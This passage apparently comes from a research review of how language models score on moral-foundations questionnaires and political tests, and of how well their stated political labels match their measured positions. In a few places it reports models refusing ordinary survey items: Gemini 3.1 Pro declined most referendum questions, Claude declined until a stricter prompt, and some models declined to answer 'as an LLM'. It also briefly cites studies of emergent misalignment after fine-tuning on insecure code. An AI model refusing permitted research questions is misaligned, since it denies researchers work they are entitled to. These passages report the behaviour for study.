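| Moderate Americans | 3.37 | 3.42 | 2.67 | 2.75 | 2.10 | 0.89 |

Thirteen of the 15 models have a P above 1.6. The exceptions are GPT-4.1 Nano, whose profile is nearly flat, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose scores may be unreliable. Sonnet's published standard errors are 0 for care and 1 for fairness, which is consistent with only two usable answers per foundation (for example, answers of 2 and 4 have a mean of 3 and a standard error of 1). The model may have declined most of the items.

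The average model has a liberal P but not the typical liberal profile. Liberals differ from moderates mainly in their lower scores on loyalty, authority and purity. The models score almost the same as moderates on those three, and about five sixths of the difference in P between models and moderates comes from the models' higher scores on care and fairness. The open-weight model Gemma 4 differs from the Norwegian sample in the same way. It scores about one scale point higher on care and fairness, and close to the human averages on the other three. Training that rewards concern for users' welfare could produce this pattern without any political lean.

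P also assumes that the foundations form two groups, which may not be true of models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of 14 models and found that the models represent the five foundations distinctly, in a way that aligns with human judgments. But Kirgis found that models that judged care violations severely also tended to judge authority and purity violations severely, while the link between care and fairness was weaker. In the Norwegian study, one of the Qwen models scored far above people on purity but not on loyalty or authority. A study that reports P should therefore also report all five scores.

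The content of the items also makes the scores harder to interpret. One authority item states that men and women have different roles to play in society, and one fairness item condemns the inheritance of wealth. *Remapping the foundations of morality*, which analyzed answers from British volunteers and four other samples, found a left-right dimension running through items like these. Some agreement between a model's political label and its P is therefore expected, because both partly measure political opinion. Other items assume that the respondent is human. A model may give a low rating to "I am proud of my country's history" because it has no country, which will lower its loyalty score.

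### Flat profiles and the habit of agreeing

The MFQ has no reverse-worded items, so every high rating raises a foundation score. The scores alone therefore can't distinguish broad moral concern from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

*Remapping the foundations of morality* found that its statistical model fitted the British answers better with a general factor that raised the ratings on all items together. The paper describes this factor as "possibly representing acquiescence bias", though it could also reflect how much people care about morality in general.

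Acquiescence is a possible explanation for a language model's flat profile, but it can't be assumed. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". It also cites Braun's experiment in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), where models answered 37,975 variations of survey-style questions about legal texts and leaned towards "no" in English.

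*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) shows another way a model can end up with a flat profile. Before fine-tuning, the models in the study put more weight on care and fairness than on authority and purity. After fine-tuning on insecure code, most of them rated everything near the top of the scale. A reader who saw only the flat scores might have called the fine-tuned models conservative.

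The catch items offer a partial check. Andersen and Dichas calculated the probability that each model would answer both catch items sensibly, and set the pass mark at 92.2%, the share of their Norwegian respondents who did so. Only three of the six models passed. The other three still had average scores close to the human ones on every foundation, because ratings unrelated to the items' content can average out near the middle of the human range.

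They then reversed the scale, so that 1 stood for the highest rating and 6 for the lowest. Qwen3-8B's probability of passing fell from 99% to 30%, which suggests that it had been responding to the position of the digits more than to their meaning. Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B passed both ways, but their distance to the Norwegians still changed a lot. Andersen and Dichas measured it as

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

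where x is the model's five scores, μ the human averages and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much people's scores vary and how they vary together. The formula gives less weight to a gap in a direction where people themselves differ widely. Reversing the scale cut d² from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma 4 and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3-14B. Since neither direction is obviously the right one, Andersen and Dichas use the midpoint.

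A persona can also change whether a model engages with the questionnaire. When the prompt described Qwen3-8B as an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent, its probability of passing with the reversed scale rose from 30% to 98%. If such a persona were added to get cleaner answers, the test would no longer measure the model in its default condition.

### Rating concrete violations

In 2015, Clifford and colleagues wrote the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of scenes that respondents rate for wrongness. In each scene, someone violates a single foundation. In an authority scene, a girl disobeys her father and takes the car after her curfew. In a loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. The set also covers liberty, as in a scene where a man tells his fiancée to switch to his political party.

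Every scene describes a violation, so a generally severe respondent will score high on all the foundations, much as an agreeable one does on the MFQ. To control for this, the set includes scenes in which someone only breaks a social convention, such as by refusing to replace an old rotary phone. A respondent who condemns that is probably severe about everything.

In a study published in November 2025, Kirgis gave 116 vignettes to 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Kirgis sent each vignette in a separate request, using the developer's default settings. For most models, the rating is an average of ten answers. For xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, it is the sum of the three most likely ratings, each multiplied by its probability. The formula doesn't rescale these probabilities to add up to 1, so it slightly understates the rating whenever a model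 gives any probability to a fourth option.

The human baseline is the average rating of each vignette in Clifford and colleagues' US survey. For each developer and foundation, Kirgis calculated

Δ = average of (model's rating − human average for that vignette)

A positive Δ means that the models condemned the violations more severely than Americans did. Kirgis found that, across developers, Δ was generally positive for care, fairness and liberty and negative for loyalty, authority and purity. The largest gap was on loyalty, where OpenAI's models were especially lenient. The models' ranking of the foundations by severity was still broadly similar to the human one.

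Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the human average than the more recent and capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Almost every developer's larger models were further from this average than its smaller ones, and showed less concern for loyalty and authority. Most developers' models gave ratings of about zero on the social conventions, but those from xAI and Meta were at least as severe as people. Models from these two developers may therefore appear close to the human average partly because they are severe in general.

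Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. The experiment can't test this because it compares finished models, not stages of training. The baseline is a single survey, a decade older than the models, that doesn't separate respondents by political label. Comparing models with it can show that they differ from the average American in a liberal direction, but not that they match American liberals.

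### Why early studies found conservative profiles

Some early studies reached the opposite conclusion. Pellert and colleagues' *AI Psychometrics* (2024) reported emphases associated with conservatives in older models. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They found that the default scores were mostly closest to those of politically conservative people. The studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

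| Study | Models | Instrument and scoring | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues | GPT-3 versions, PaLM | MFQ; 50 repeats, most common answer | Web volunteers and students in the US and South Korea, grouped by politics |
| Kirgis | 21 models, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 and rivals | Vignettes; ten answers or probabilities | One US sample, all politics together |
| Costa and colleagues | 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 | MFQ; mean of ten answers | None |
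| Andersen and Dichas | Six open-weight models | Norwegian MFQ; probabilities and catch items | 1,282 Norwegians |

Differences between older and newer models probably explain part of the change. The newest version of GPT-3 that Abdulhai and colleagues tested, DaVinci3, was closest to moderate Koreans, while the older DaVinci2 was closest to conservative web volunteers. They believed OpenAI had trained DaVinci3 with human feedback, and they suggest that the training text had a slight conservative bias, which the feedback may have corrected. This comparison covers only two models, but later results are consistent with it. Fourteen of the 15 models in Costa and colleagues' data score higher on both care and fairness than on any other foundation.

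The method of comparison could also have produced the conservative result. Abdulhai and colleagues added up the absolute differences between a model's five scores and each human group's, so a general tendency to rate items highly could change which group was closest. Suppose liberals average 3.6, 3.6, 2.1, 2.1 and 1.5, and conservatives average 3 on everything. A model that scores one point above the liberals on every foundation has the same P as they do, 1.7, but its distance is 5.0 from the liberals and only 3.9 from the conservatives. A model that gives nearly the same rating to every item can also end up close to the conservatives, because their five scores vary the least.

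The prompts differed as well. Abdulhai and colleagues included an example question with a rating already filled in, and varied that rating to avoid biasing the results, whereas Costa and colleagues gave no example. Language can matter too. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gave the MFQ to the same models in six languages and found relatively high and even scores in Chinese and a distinctive rise in purity scores in Hindi. It uses the questionnaire as a supplementary check and relies mainly on the models' decisions.

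Recent models emphasise care and fairness on both the vignettes and the MFQ, which makes the newer result more convincing than the older one. The results are less consistent for the binding foundations, where models score below the human average on the vignettes but close to moderates on the MFQ. This could be because the instruments differ or because the human comparison groups do. None of these studies tested the frontier models of late 2026.

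### The revised questionnaire

Atari and colleagues developed a second version, the MFQ-2, with data from 25 populations. Their main theoretical change was to split fairness into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match merit or effort). Someone can value both. Atari and colleagues also wanted to improve measurement, because the original scales were often unreliable by the usual standard, particularly outside Western countries, and the five-foundation structure fitted the data poorly.

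Respondents to the MFQ-2 rate 36 items from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"), according to *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025). This wording makes every item an explicit self-description. That is a disadvantage when studying whether models describe themselves accurately, because it makes the measured profile more like the stated identity it is supposed to check.

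Researchers have begun to use the MFQ-2 with models, but often for other purposes. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) gave it to models that were playing assigned personas, so its scores don't describe the default condition. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) tested models before and after harmful fine-tuning, but it reports scores on a scale that includes negative values, so they can't be compared directly with human averages on the 1-to-5 scale. The names of the foundations also need checking, because *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) lists fairness and liberty among the six, while Atari and colleagues list equality and proportionality.

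Computing P from the MFQ-2 requires deciding how to treat proportionality. Suppose a model scores 4 on care, 4 on equality, 2 on proportionality and 2 on each binding foundation. Its P is 2.0 if equality replaces fairness, and 1.5 if the average of equality and proportionality replaces it.

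## Comparing the stated label with measured political positions

No published study appears to have asked a set of models for their political labels, scored the same models' positions separately and reported how well the two agree. Many researchers have measured positions, but most mention the label only in passing. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) came close with a single model in *More human than human*. They recorded ChatGPT's statement that it was impartial, then found that its answers to the Political Compass Test resembled the ones it gave when they told it to play a Democrat.

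Debevc and colleagues approached the question indirectly. When they told their models to answer as centrists, the resulting coordinates were close to the default ones. They take this to mean that the models effectively "perceive" their default stance as centrist, although the default answers of all but the smallest model lean left and libertarian when counted item by item. But they didn't ask the models what they would call themselves, and the similarity between the two sets of answers doesn't show what the models would have said. Comparing a model's stated label directly with its measured positions would be easy to set up, and researchers have already tried out most of the parts.

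### Measuring the distance to human groups

The comparison needs a set of issues on which the model and people with known labels have answered the same questions in the same format. For each group of people, the researcher calculates the mean absolute difference

D = (1/k) × Σ |mᵢ − gᵢ|

where k is the number of issues, mᵢ the model's score on issue i and gᵢ the group's average score. The group with the smallest D is the one the model most resembles, and its name goes beside the model's stated label.

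The figures below are invented for illustration. Scores run from −2 (liberal) to +2 (conservative), and the model calls itself "moderate".

| Issue | Model | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | −0.8 | −1.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Health care | −1.2 | −1.4 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Immigration | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Policing | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Environment | −1.3 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
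| **Distance from model** | | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.60 |

The model is nearest to the liberals, so its label, "moderate", does not match its positions. If it took the same side on every issue but hedged more, halving all five of its scores, its distance from the liberals would rise to 0.73, its distance from the moderates would fall to 0.27, and the label would become correct. A study should also report on how many issues the model takes the liberal side, because D depends on both which side the model takes and how strongly it takes it.

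When Gemma 3 27B played a centrist in Debevc and colleagues' experiment, it took much the same sides as it did by default, but less firmly. By default, it chose one of the two "strongly" options on 61% of the economic statements and 57% of the social ones. As a centrist, it did so on 21% and 26%. The share of its answers that pointed left on economics fell only from 71% to 64%, and the share that pointed in a libertarian direction stayed at about 70%.

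Checking a label against the nearest group average is also a harsh test, since people who share a label differ widely, as the self-described moderates in Claassen and colleagues' survey did. A fairer test is whether the model's positions are unusual among people who chose the same label. Sabin-Miller and colleagues provide a benchmark. The line they fitted to their American respondents pairs a label of exactly 0, the centre, with a policy score of −8. A model that gave itself a 0 and scored −8 would match its label as well as the typical American does. A score of −25 would put it 17 points to the left of people with the same label, and about where the line puts a "very liberal" respondent.

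### When every model gives the same label

Suppose a researcher collects labels and positions from 20 models and all 20 call themselves neutral. The usual statistic for agreement is the correlation

r = cov(L, M) / (s_L × s_M)

where L is the label, M the measured position, cov their covariance (how far they vary together) and s the standard deviation of each. When L never varies, both the covariance and s_L are zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The correlation is then undefined, which is different from a correlation of zero. It would be a mistake to report that the labels "fail to track" the positions, because the data can't show whether they would. One dissenting model barely helps. If 19 models answer "neutral" and one answers "liberal", the whole result depends on where that one model scores.

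Researchers can still test whether the shared label is accurate by comparing the models' average position with that of people who describe themselves the same way, and reporting how much the models vary around their average. If the models' policy scores range from −30 to 0, "neutral" can't describe all of them equally well.

Another option is to ask for a more precise label. A model that always answers "neutral" may still assign different probabilities to "liberal" and "conservative", or give a usable answer when asked whether its positions are to the left or right of the average American voter's. The sample could also include models deliberately trained to lean left or right. These would show whether a model's stated label can change with its measured positions, but not whether it does in ordinary assistants.

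Models' measured positions also vary little. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates. On the main left-right dimension, the models differed less from one another than members of parliament did within four of the six major parties. With so little variation, even an informative label might correlate weakly with position.

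### Finding the nearest assigned label

Motoki and colleagues avoided the need for a stated label by assigning several and checking which one changed the answers least. They gave ChatGPT the Political Compass Test with no identity, then told it to answer as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. They ran each version 100 times with the statements in random order. From those runs, they estimated a mean answer to each statement, then fitted

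default answerᵢ = β₀ + β₁ × (answer as a Democrat)ᵢ + errorᵢ

and the same equation with the Republican answers. A β₁ well above zero means that the default answers rise and fall with the persona's. The default answers followed the Democrat's. In versions for Brazil and the United Kingdom, they sided with supporters of Lula and the Labour Party. As checks, Motoki and colleagues also used radical personas, politically neutral questions and members of various professions. They did this work in spring 2023 with version 3.5, according to the University of East Anglia, so the result describes a model that is now several generations old.

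The method compares a model with its own impression of a Democrat, which may be a caricature. For this reason, *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) uses real respondents from 32 countries instead of personas. The equation also tests only whether two sets of answers have the same pattern. If the default answers were all one step more conservative than the Democrat's, the difference would appear in β₀, and β₁ would still be 1.

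The choice of personas matters even more. Motoki and colleagues didn't include a centrist, so their main test could only produce a Democrat, a Republican or no clear winner. Debevc and colleagues did include one and found that the default was close to it. Tan and Lee (2025) also included a centrist in *Unmasking Implicit Bias* and got the same result.

Tan and Lee gave five small models 100 everyday scenes, such as an employee asking a supervisor to approve a presentation. The model spoke as one of the two characters, either with no demographic description or with one that came from a list of nine traits, including race, age and political stance. A separate program turned each reply into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Tan and Lee then calculated the cosine distance

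C = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

between the reply with a description (a) and the reply without one (b). C is zero when the vectors point the same way. They treated the description with the smallest average C as the model's default, and the result was a middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, white, atheist man with centrist views.

This is weak evidence about politics. Few of the scenes require a political opinion, and "centrist" may change a reply less than "conservative" because it gives the model less to act on. The same could be true of "able-bodied". The model was also speaking for a fictional character, whose default traits may differ from the assistant's.

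### How the position changes with the comparison

To judge a label, a researcher needs a measured position that is reasonably settled, and Barmettler's study gives reason to doubt that there is one. It scored agreement on Smartvote as

agreement = 100 × (1 − mean squared difference / 100²)

with each answer running from 0 (no) to 100 (yes). The models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Barmettler then put 48 real federal referenda, held between March 2021 and March 2026, to nine flagship models. Each model read the official summary and voted yes or no. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 98% of the questions in the main condition, which left eight.

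On the Smartvote questionnaire, the average correlation between a party's left-to-right position and these eight models' agreement with it was −0.77. On the referenda it was +0.34, and five of the eight agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. Their agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points lower on the referenda.

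Barmettler suggests that the models support progressive principles but are less likely to back a proposal once it has concrete costs. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. But the other six models voted yes about half the time, so a general reluctance to support change can't explain their move to the centre.

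The models may have remembered the vote results. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority 97.9% of the time. A model that reproduced every result would agree with each party as often as that party had been on the winning side. If the centre parties won most often, which is plausible for parties that sit between two blocs, such a model would look centrist. This contradicts Barmettler's argument that memory couldn't have caused the shift because it doesn't determine which party a model's vote matches. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the majority on votes held after the models' release dates, but some models had only eight such votes.

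Barmettler also reports that a model's position on Smartvote doesn't predict its direction on the referenda (correlation −0.25). With eight models, the 95% interval is roughly −0.8 to 0.6, so a fairly strong positive relation remains possible. The shift of the whole group towards the centre is much better supported than the claim that the two measures are unrelated.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Swedish election of September 2026, used written texts instead of votes to measure models' political positions. The researchers combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as an opinion piece or a speech, and wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of each combination. Six models produced about 148,000 texts. Another model rated each text from entirely in favour of the proposal (+2) to entirely against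 it (−2), and the researchers compared the average rating for the neutral version with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. They had not finished the human check of those ratings when they published.

All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, with mean absolute distances of 1.45 to 1.52, but the differences between parties were not significant for any model after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes the chatbots as usually ending up in the middle of Swedish politics, with Grok as the exception.

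The distances may say less about the middle than that headline suggests. The party positions are coded −2, −1, 1 or 2, never 0. For a model score b between −1 and 1 and a party position p,

|b − p| = |p| − b × sign(p)

where sign(p) is 1 for a party in favour and −1 for a party against. Averaged over all the issues, the distance is the strength of the party's positions minus the model's agreement with them. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text would have no agreement to subtract. Its distance from every party would be between 1 and 2, and its "nearest" party would be the one with the mildest positions. All 48 distances in the study lie between 1.45 and 1.92.

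A model can also get a middling score by going along with whatever the task proposes. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act, which are opposite causes in Swedish politics. A model that argues for both in turn is better described as compliant than neutral. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals when the wording was neutral. GPT reached the middle in a different way, by writing mainly balanced text on 77 of them, and it would be fair to call its texts neutral.

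The party closest to a model's positions also depends on the country. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) places models close to moderate or mildly traditional parties on the social axis in the Netherlands. In Spain, it places them nearest to the centre-left Socialists and two Catalan nationalist parties.

### When a moderate average hides partisan positions

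Even within one country, a model can appear centrist or extreme depending on the group it is compared with. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 43 models vote on 1,221 bills from the US Congress, decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases and answer 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 voters. Compared with legislators, the models spread across nearly the whole gap between the two parties. Compared with voters, every model was on the Democratic side, and the most liberal were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the bills and among the most liberal on the survey.

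Aldahoul and colleagues' prompts assigned a role, such as "Pretend you are a U.S. voter", so these are not quite the models' default answers. They repeated the survey without the role and compared the answers using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged about 0.7, no lower than when they only reworded the role. When they asked for answers "as an LLM", several models refused. Those that still answered most questions largely kept their positions, with an average kappa above 0.6.

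Aldahoul and colleagues argue that an apparently moderate model often combines strongly partisan positions that cancel out. Mistral Large, for instance, was liberal on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. If this is common, a model's self-description as "moderate" could be accurate on average but misleading on almost every issue.

Their survey data support only part of this. Counting each model's position on each issue separately, about half were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Because the liberal positions were so much more common, the two didn't cancel out, and every model's overall score was on the Democratic side.

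Their measure of inconsistency has a further limit. They coded each liberal answer as −1 and each conservative answer as +1, then calculated the variance of a respondent's 46 answers. With codes like these,

variance = 1 − m²

where m is the respondent's average. The models' mean variance was 0.60, which corresponds to a respondent who gives answers on the same side about 82% of the time. For the median voter, at 0.79, the figure is about 73%. The variance therefore restates how far the average is from the centre. It can't separate people with mild views from people with strong, conflicting ones, because a question with only "support" and "oppose" as answers has no room for a mild view.

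The conversations in the same study are more convincing on this point because replies could be neutral. Aldahoul and colleagues gave five newer models real political questions that users had asked ChatGPT. Three other models judged whether each reply was liberal, conservative or neutral, but their agreement was fairly low (a kappa of 0.38). The net lean was the share of liberal replies minus the share of conservative ones.

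| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Net liberal lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ChatGPT replies | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | 6.3 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 7.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | 14.8 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | 23.5 points |

Grok's net political lean is almost as moderate as the original ChatGPT's. But a third of Grok's replies took a side, compared with a fifth of ChatGPT's, and Grok tended to be conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice. The label "moderate" therefore describes ChatGPT's replies much better than Grok's.

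### Is the neutral label wrong?

One reading of these results is that the left lean is real, and that when a model describes itself as neutral, that description is inaccurate. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) provides some of the best support for this reading because it doesn't rely on questionnaires alone. Rozado checked whether 20 chat models used phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, classified the viewpoints in their policy recommendations, measured how positively they wrote about 290 public figures, and gave them three political orientation tests. The chat models were left of centre on average by all four methods.

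Each method has a weakness. Rozado notes that Democratic phrases such as "gun violence" may be more common in everyday English, and two of the methods relied on another language model, GPT-4o mini, to do the classifying. But the phrase measure correlated at 0.80 with published bias ratings of 48 news outlets, and four such different methods are unlikely to all err in the same direction. The methods agree less well on base models, which have only been through pretraining. Base models score at the centre on the orientation tests but show a very mild left lean on the other methods.

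Comparisons with real voters also show a left lean. In Törnberg and Schimmel's comparison, all six models were closer to Democrats by default. When models wrote texts on American issues in *IssueBench* (2025), their support for same-sex marriage ranged from +0.91 to +0.95 on a scale from −1 to 1, in line with Democratic voters.

Aldahoul and colleagues compared three model families before and after post-training. The base models mostly scored near the centre of the voter survey, and the finished assistants scored near strong Democrats. This suggests how a model's stated label and measured positions could differ, because post-training also shapes how models describe themselves and nothing in the process requires the two to agree.

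The other reading is that a model has no single political position for its label to match. Much of the support for this comes from the Swiss referenda and from models like GLM 5 Turbo, whose positions change with the task. The questionnaires themselves also don't always agree. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the Political Compass Test and two similar tests, 8Values and SapplyValues. The three economic scales agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. But the Political Compass's libertarian-authoritarian axis correlated at only 0.03 with SapplyValues' scale of authority, and at 0.72 with its scale of cultural progressivism. A model's description of itself as "libertarian" could therefore match its result on one test but not on another that uses the same word.

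Sakhawat and colleagues also had the models rate the political bias of 1,063 news articles on a seven-point scale from far left to far right, and compared the ratings with those of Ground News, which combines assessments from media monitors. The models' questionnaire positions didn't significantly predict their errors. This is only modest evidence for the second reading, because recognising bias is partly a skill, which a left-leaning reader can have. Ground News also rates whole outlets, so an article may be less biased than its label. And with only 26 models, even a simple correlation would need to exceed about 0.39 to be significant.

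A model's answers to a given questionnaire are fairly stable, so the measurements are not mostly noise, although the model's answers to another kind of task may be different. In a part of the same study that used seven models and ten wordings of the prompt, differences between the models accounted for more than 90% of the variation on each axis reported, and the wording for less than 2%.

The evidence therefore counts against some labels more than others. "I'm a centrist" is usually wrong for an assistant answering American survey questions, if it means the centre of American public opinion. The label may be accurate for the assistant's votes on Swiss referenda, and it is at least defensible for GPT's essays on Swedish policy. "I have no political views" is harder to test. Left-leaning answers show that the model's output has a political direction, but a questionnaire can't establish whether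 there are views behind that output.

It is unclear whether models are unusual in shifting their positions between tasks, because these studies don't measure how people shift across the same tasks. Swiss voters who completed Smartvote and then voted in the 48 referenda would provide that comparison.

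## Giving a model a label or values and checking whether the rest follows

If every assistant calls itself neutral, researchers can't measure how closely labels follow values. They can create the missing variation by assigning a label or values in the prompt. They tell a model that it is a conservative and score its moral values, or give it a set of moral values and measure its politics. Because only the prompt changes, this also shows whether one influences the other. Researchers can then compare the results with those of people who have the same label or values. However, the results describe how well the model plays an assigned persona.

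### From a label to moral scores

An early example is Simmons's *Moral Mimicry* (2023). As Smith-Vaniz and colleagues describe it, Simmons gave models short moral scenarios and a political identity, then asked them to judge whether an action was justifiable and argue for their verdict. The arguments drew more on the moral foundations associated with the assigned identity. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found an effect in the same direction when newer models judged moral dilemmas.

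Getting the direction right is an easy test, so Smith-Vaniz and colleagues compared the size of the effect with human data. They used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, an open model without extensive safety training. Each model rated its agreement with the concrete moral statements from the 2009 study on a six-point scale and had to reply with numbers only. Claude at first refused or added justifications, and complied only after the researchers made the prompt stricter.

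There were four conditions. In the default condition, the prompt contained no identity. In the liberal and conservative conditions, it told the model to answer from the perspective of someone with that ideology, "while not centering or emphasizing this theme". In the fourth, the model received one of 28 short biographies, 14 for each side, based on Pew's data about who tends to be liberal or conservative. One describes a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in small-town Iowa. The paper says these biographies were given in addition to a political identity, but the ones it prints don't mention an ideology.

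The researchers pooled the four models and compared them with the 2009 volunteers. The table shows the models' average score minus the average for the human group. (Five of the signs differ from those in the paper's main comparison with people, because its other comparisons imply the ones shown.)

| Condition and human group | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
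| Default, against liberals | +0.18 | +0.29 | +0.95 | +1.30 | +1.70 |
| Default, against conservatives | +0.73 | +0.97 | +0.66 | +0.48 | +0.65 |
| Liberal label, against liberals | +0.22 | +0.09 | +0.20 | −0.29 | +0.03 |
| Conservative label, against conservatives | +0.80 | +0.63 | +0.80 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Liberal biography, against liberals | +0.29 | −0.07 | −0.16 | −0.54 | −0.15 |
| Conservative biography, against conservatives | +0.56 | +0.29 | +1.13 | +1.38 | +1.38 |

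The liberal label brought the models' answers within 0.3 points of human liberals' answers on every moral foundation. The conservative label worked less well, and the models still scored higher than human conservatives on all five. Biographies widened the gap between models and people, most of all for conservatives on authority and purity, where it reached 2.6 and 2.3 standard deviations.

The default answers closely resembled those given under the conservative label and differed significantly only on fairness. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues see this as a sign that the models' basic reasoning is similar to their conception of conservatism. The nearest-label method that Motoki and colleagues used would classify these models as conservative, whereas it classified ChatGPT as a Democrat. But the default scores were higher than those of both human groups on every foundation, so the resemblance may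 be due to acquiescence, a tendency to answer affirmatively. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues acknowledge that this tendency, or their own prompt, could have raised the scores. The prompt may well have contributed, since its example of a correctly formatted reply was a 5, the strongest agreement.

Models given a conservative label match human conservatives more closely when the pattern of scores is separated from their overall level. On P, the average of care and fairness minus the average of the three binding foundations, human liberals in this comparison score 1.33 points higher than human conservatives. The models' gap was 1.37 with labels, almost the same as the human gap, and 2.60 with biographies, about twice the human gap. So the models given a conservative label had roughly the right pattern at too high a level, and those given a conservative biography also exaggerated the pattern. The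 biographies may not account for all of the difference, because the label prompts included an instruction not to emphasise the ideology, which could have reduced the gap.

*Political Bias in LLMs* (Münker, 2025) also measured how consistently a model plays an assigned persona. Münker gave the MFQ to 12 open-weight models with no persona, then again after telling them they were "a politically and ethically" conservative, moderate or liberal person. Each model completed the questionnaire 50 times per condition, for a total of 2,400. Across the seven models for which the paper reports variance, answers to the same item had an average variance of 0.15 without a persona, 0.18 for liberals, 0.24 for conservatives and 0.37 for moderates.

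Münker concludes that personas make answers less consistent and suggests that "moderate" is the most ambiguous label. The figures support both claims only weakly. Variance rose in 13 of the 21 combinations of model and persona and fell in the other eight. The high average variance for moderates comes mostly from Qwen 72B, whose variance was 1.12. Without that model, the average is 0.25 for moderates and 0.26 for conservatives.

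Newer models differ even more in consistency. When Costa and colleagues had 15 models answer the MFQ as 100 different characters, repeated answers typically had a standard deviation of about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 for the least consistent models, such as Grok 4. Differences between developers accounted for 96% of the variation between models (on a logarithmic scale). Changing the character moved the ratings by fairly similar amounts in every model, so a model can respond strongly to a persona and still play it consistently. These figures can't be compared directly with Münker's because Costa and colleagues used a low temperature setting.

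Personas can be consistent without closely matching people. Münker compared the personas with three human samples: the 2009 web volunteers, 7,226 Americans and 478 South Koreans. The average distance per foundation was 0.67 between liberal personas and human liberals, and 0.97 between conservative personas and human conservatives. Larger models didn't match people any better than smaller ones.

### From moral values to a political position

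In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) reversed the experiment. They gave 12 models, including GPT-5.2, a moral profile made up of answers to a moral questionnaire, which either endorsed or rejected a value such as care. Each model then took the Political Compass Test. For each value, the researchers subtracted the model's coordinates after rejection from its coordinates after endorsement, so a negative number means the model was further to the economic left, or more libertarian on the social axis, when the profile endorsed the value.

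They also varied whose profile it was. In one framing, they described the answers as the model's own and asked for its opinion. In another, they attributed the answers to someone else and asked the model to predict how that person would respond.

| Value endorsed instead of rejected | Economic shift, own profile | Economic shift, other person | Social shift, own profile | Social shift, other person |
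|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −5.86 | −3.67 | −4.94 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −6.43 | −3.89 | −4.82 |
| Loyalty | 1.81 | 1.80 | 5.36 | 6.64 |
| Authority | 2.90 | 2.84 | 6.80 | 7.53 |
| Purity | 0.61 | 0.03 | 4.83 | 5.31 |

These shifts are large for axes that run from −10 to 10, and their directions agree with moral foundations theory. They are averages over models, and some models moved the other way, especially for care and fairness. The shifts grew when the model had to act as a political strategist and pick the answer most likely to appeal to a voter with the given profile. For authority, the shift on the social axis reached 9.28.

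Some of the effect could come from the overlap between moral and political items. But Yuan and colleagues also ran a version with no questionnaire items, in which they told the model only that it strongly endorsed or rejected a value. The shifts for the five foundations were about as large, so overlap can't explain most of them.

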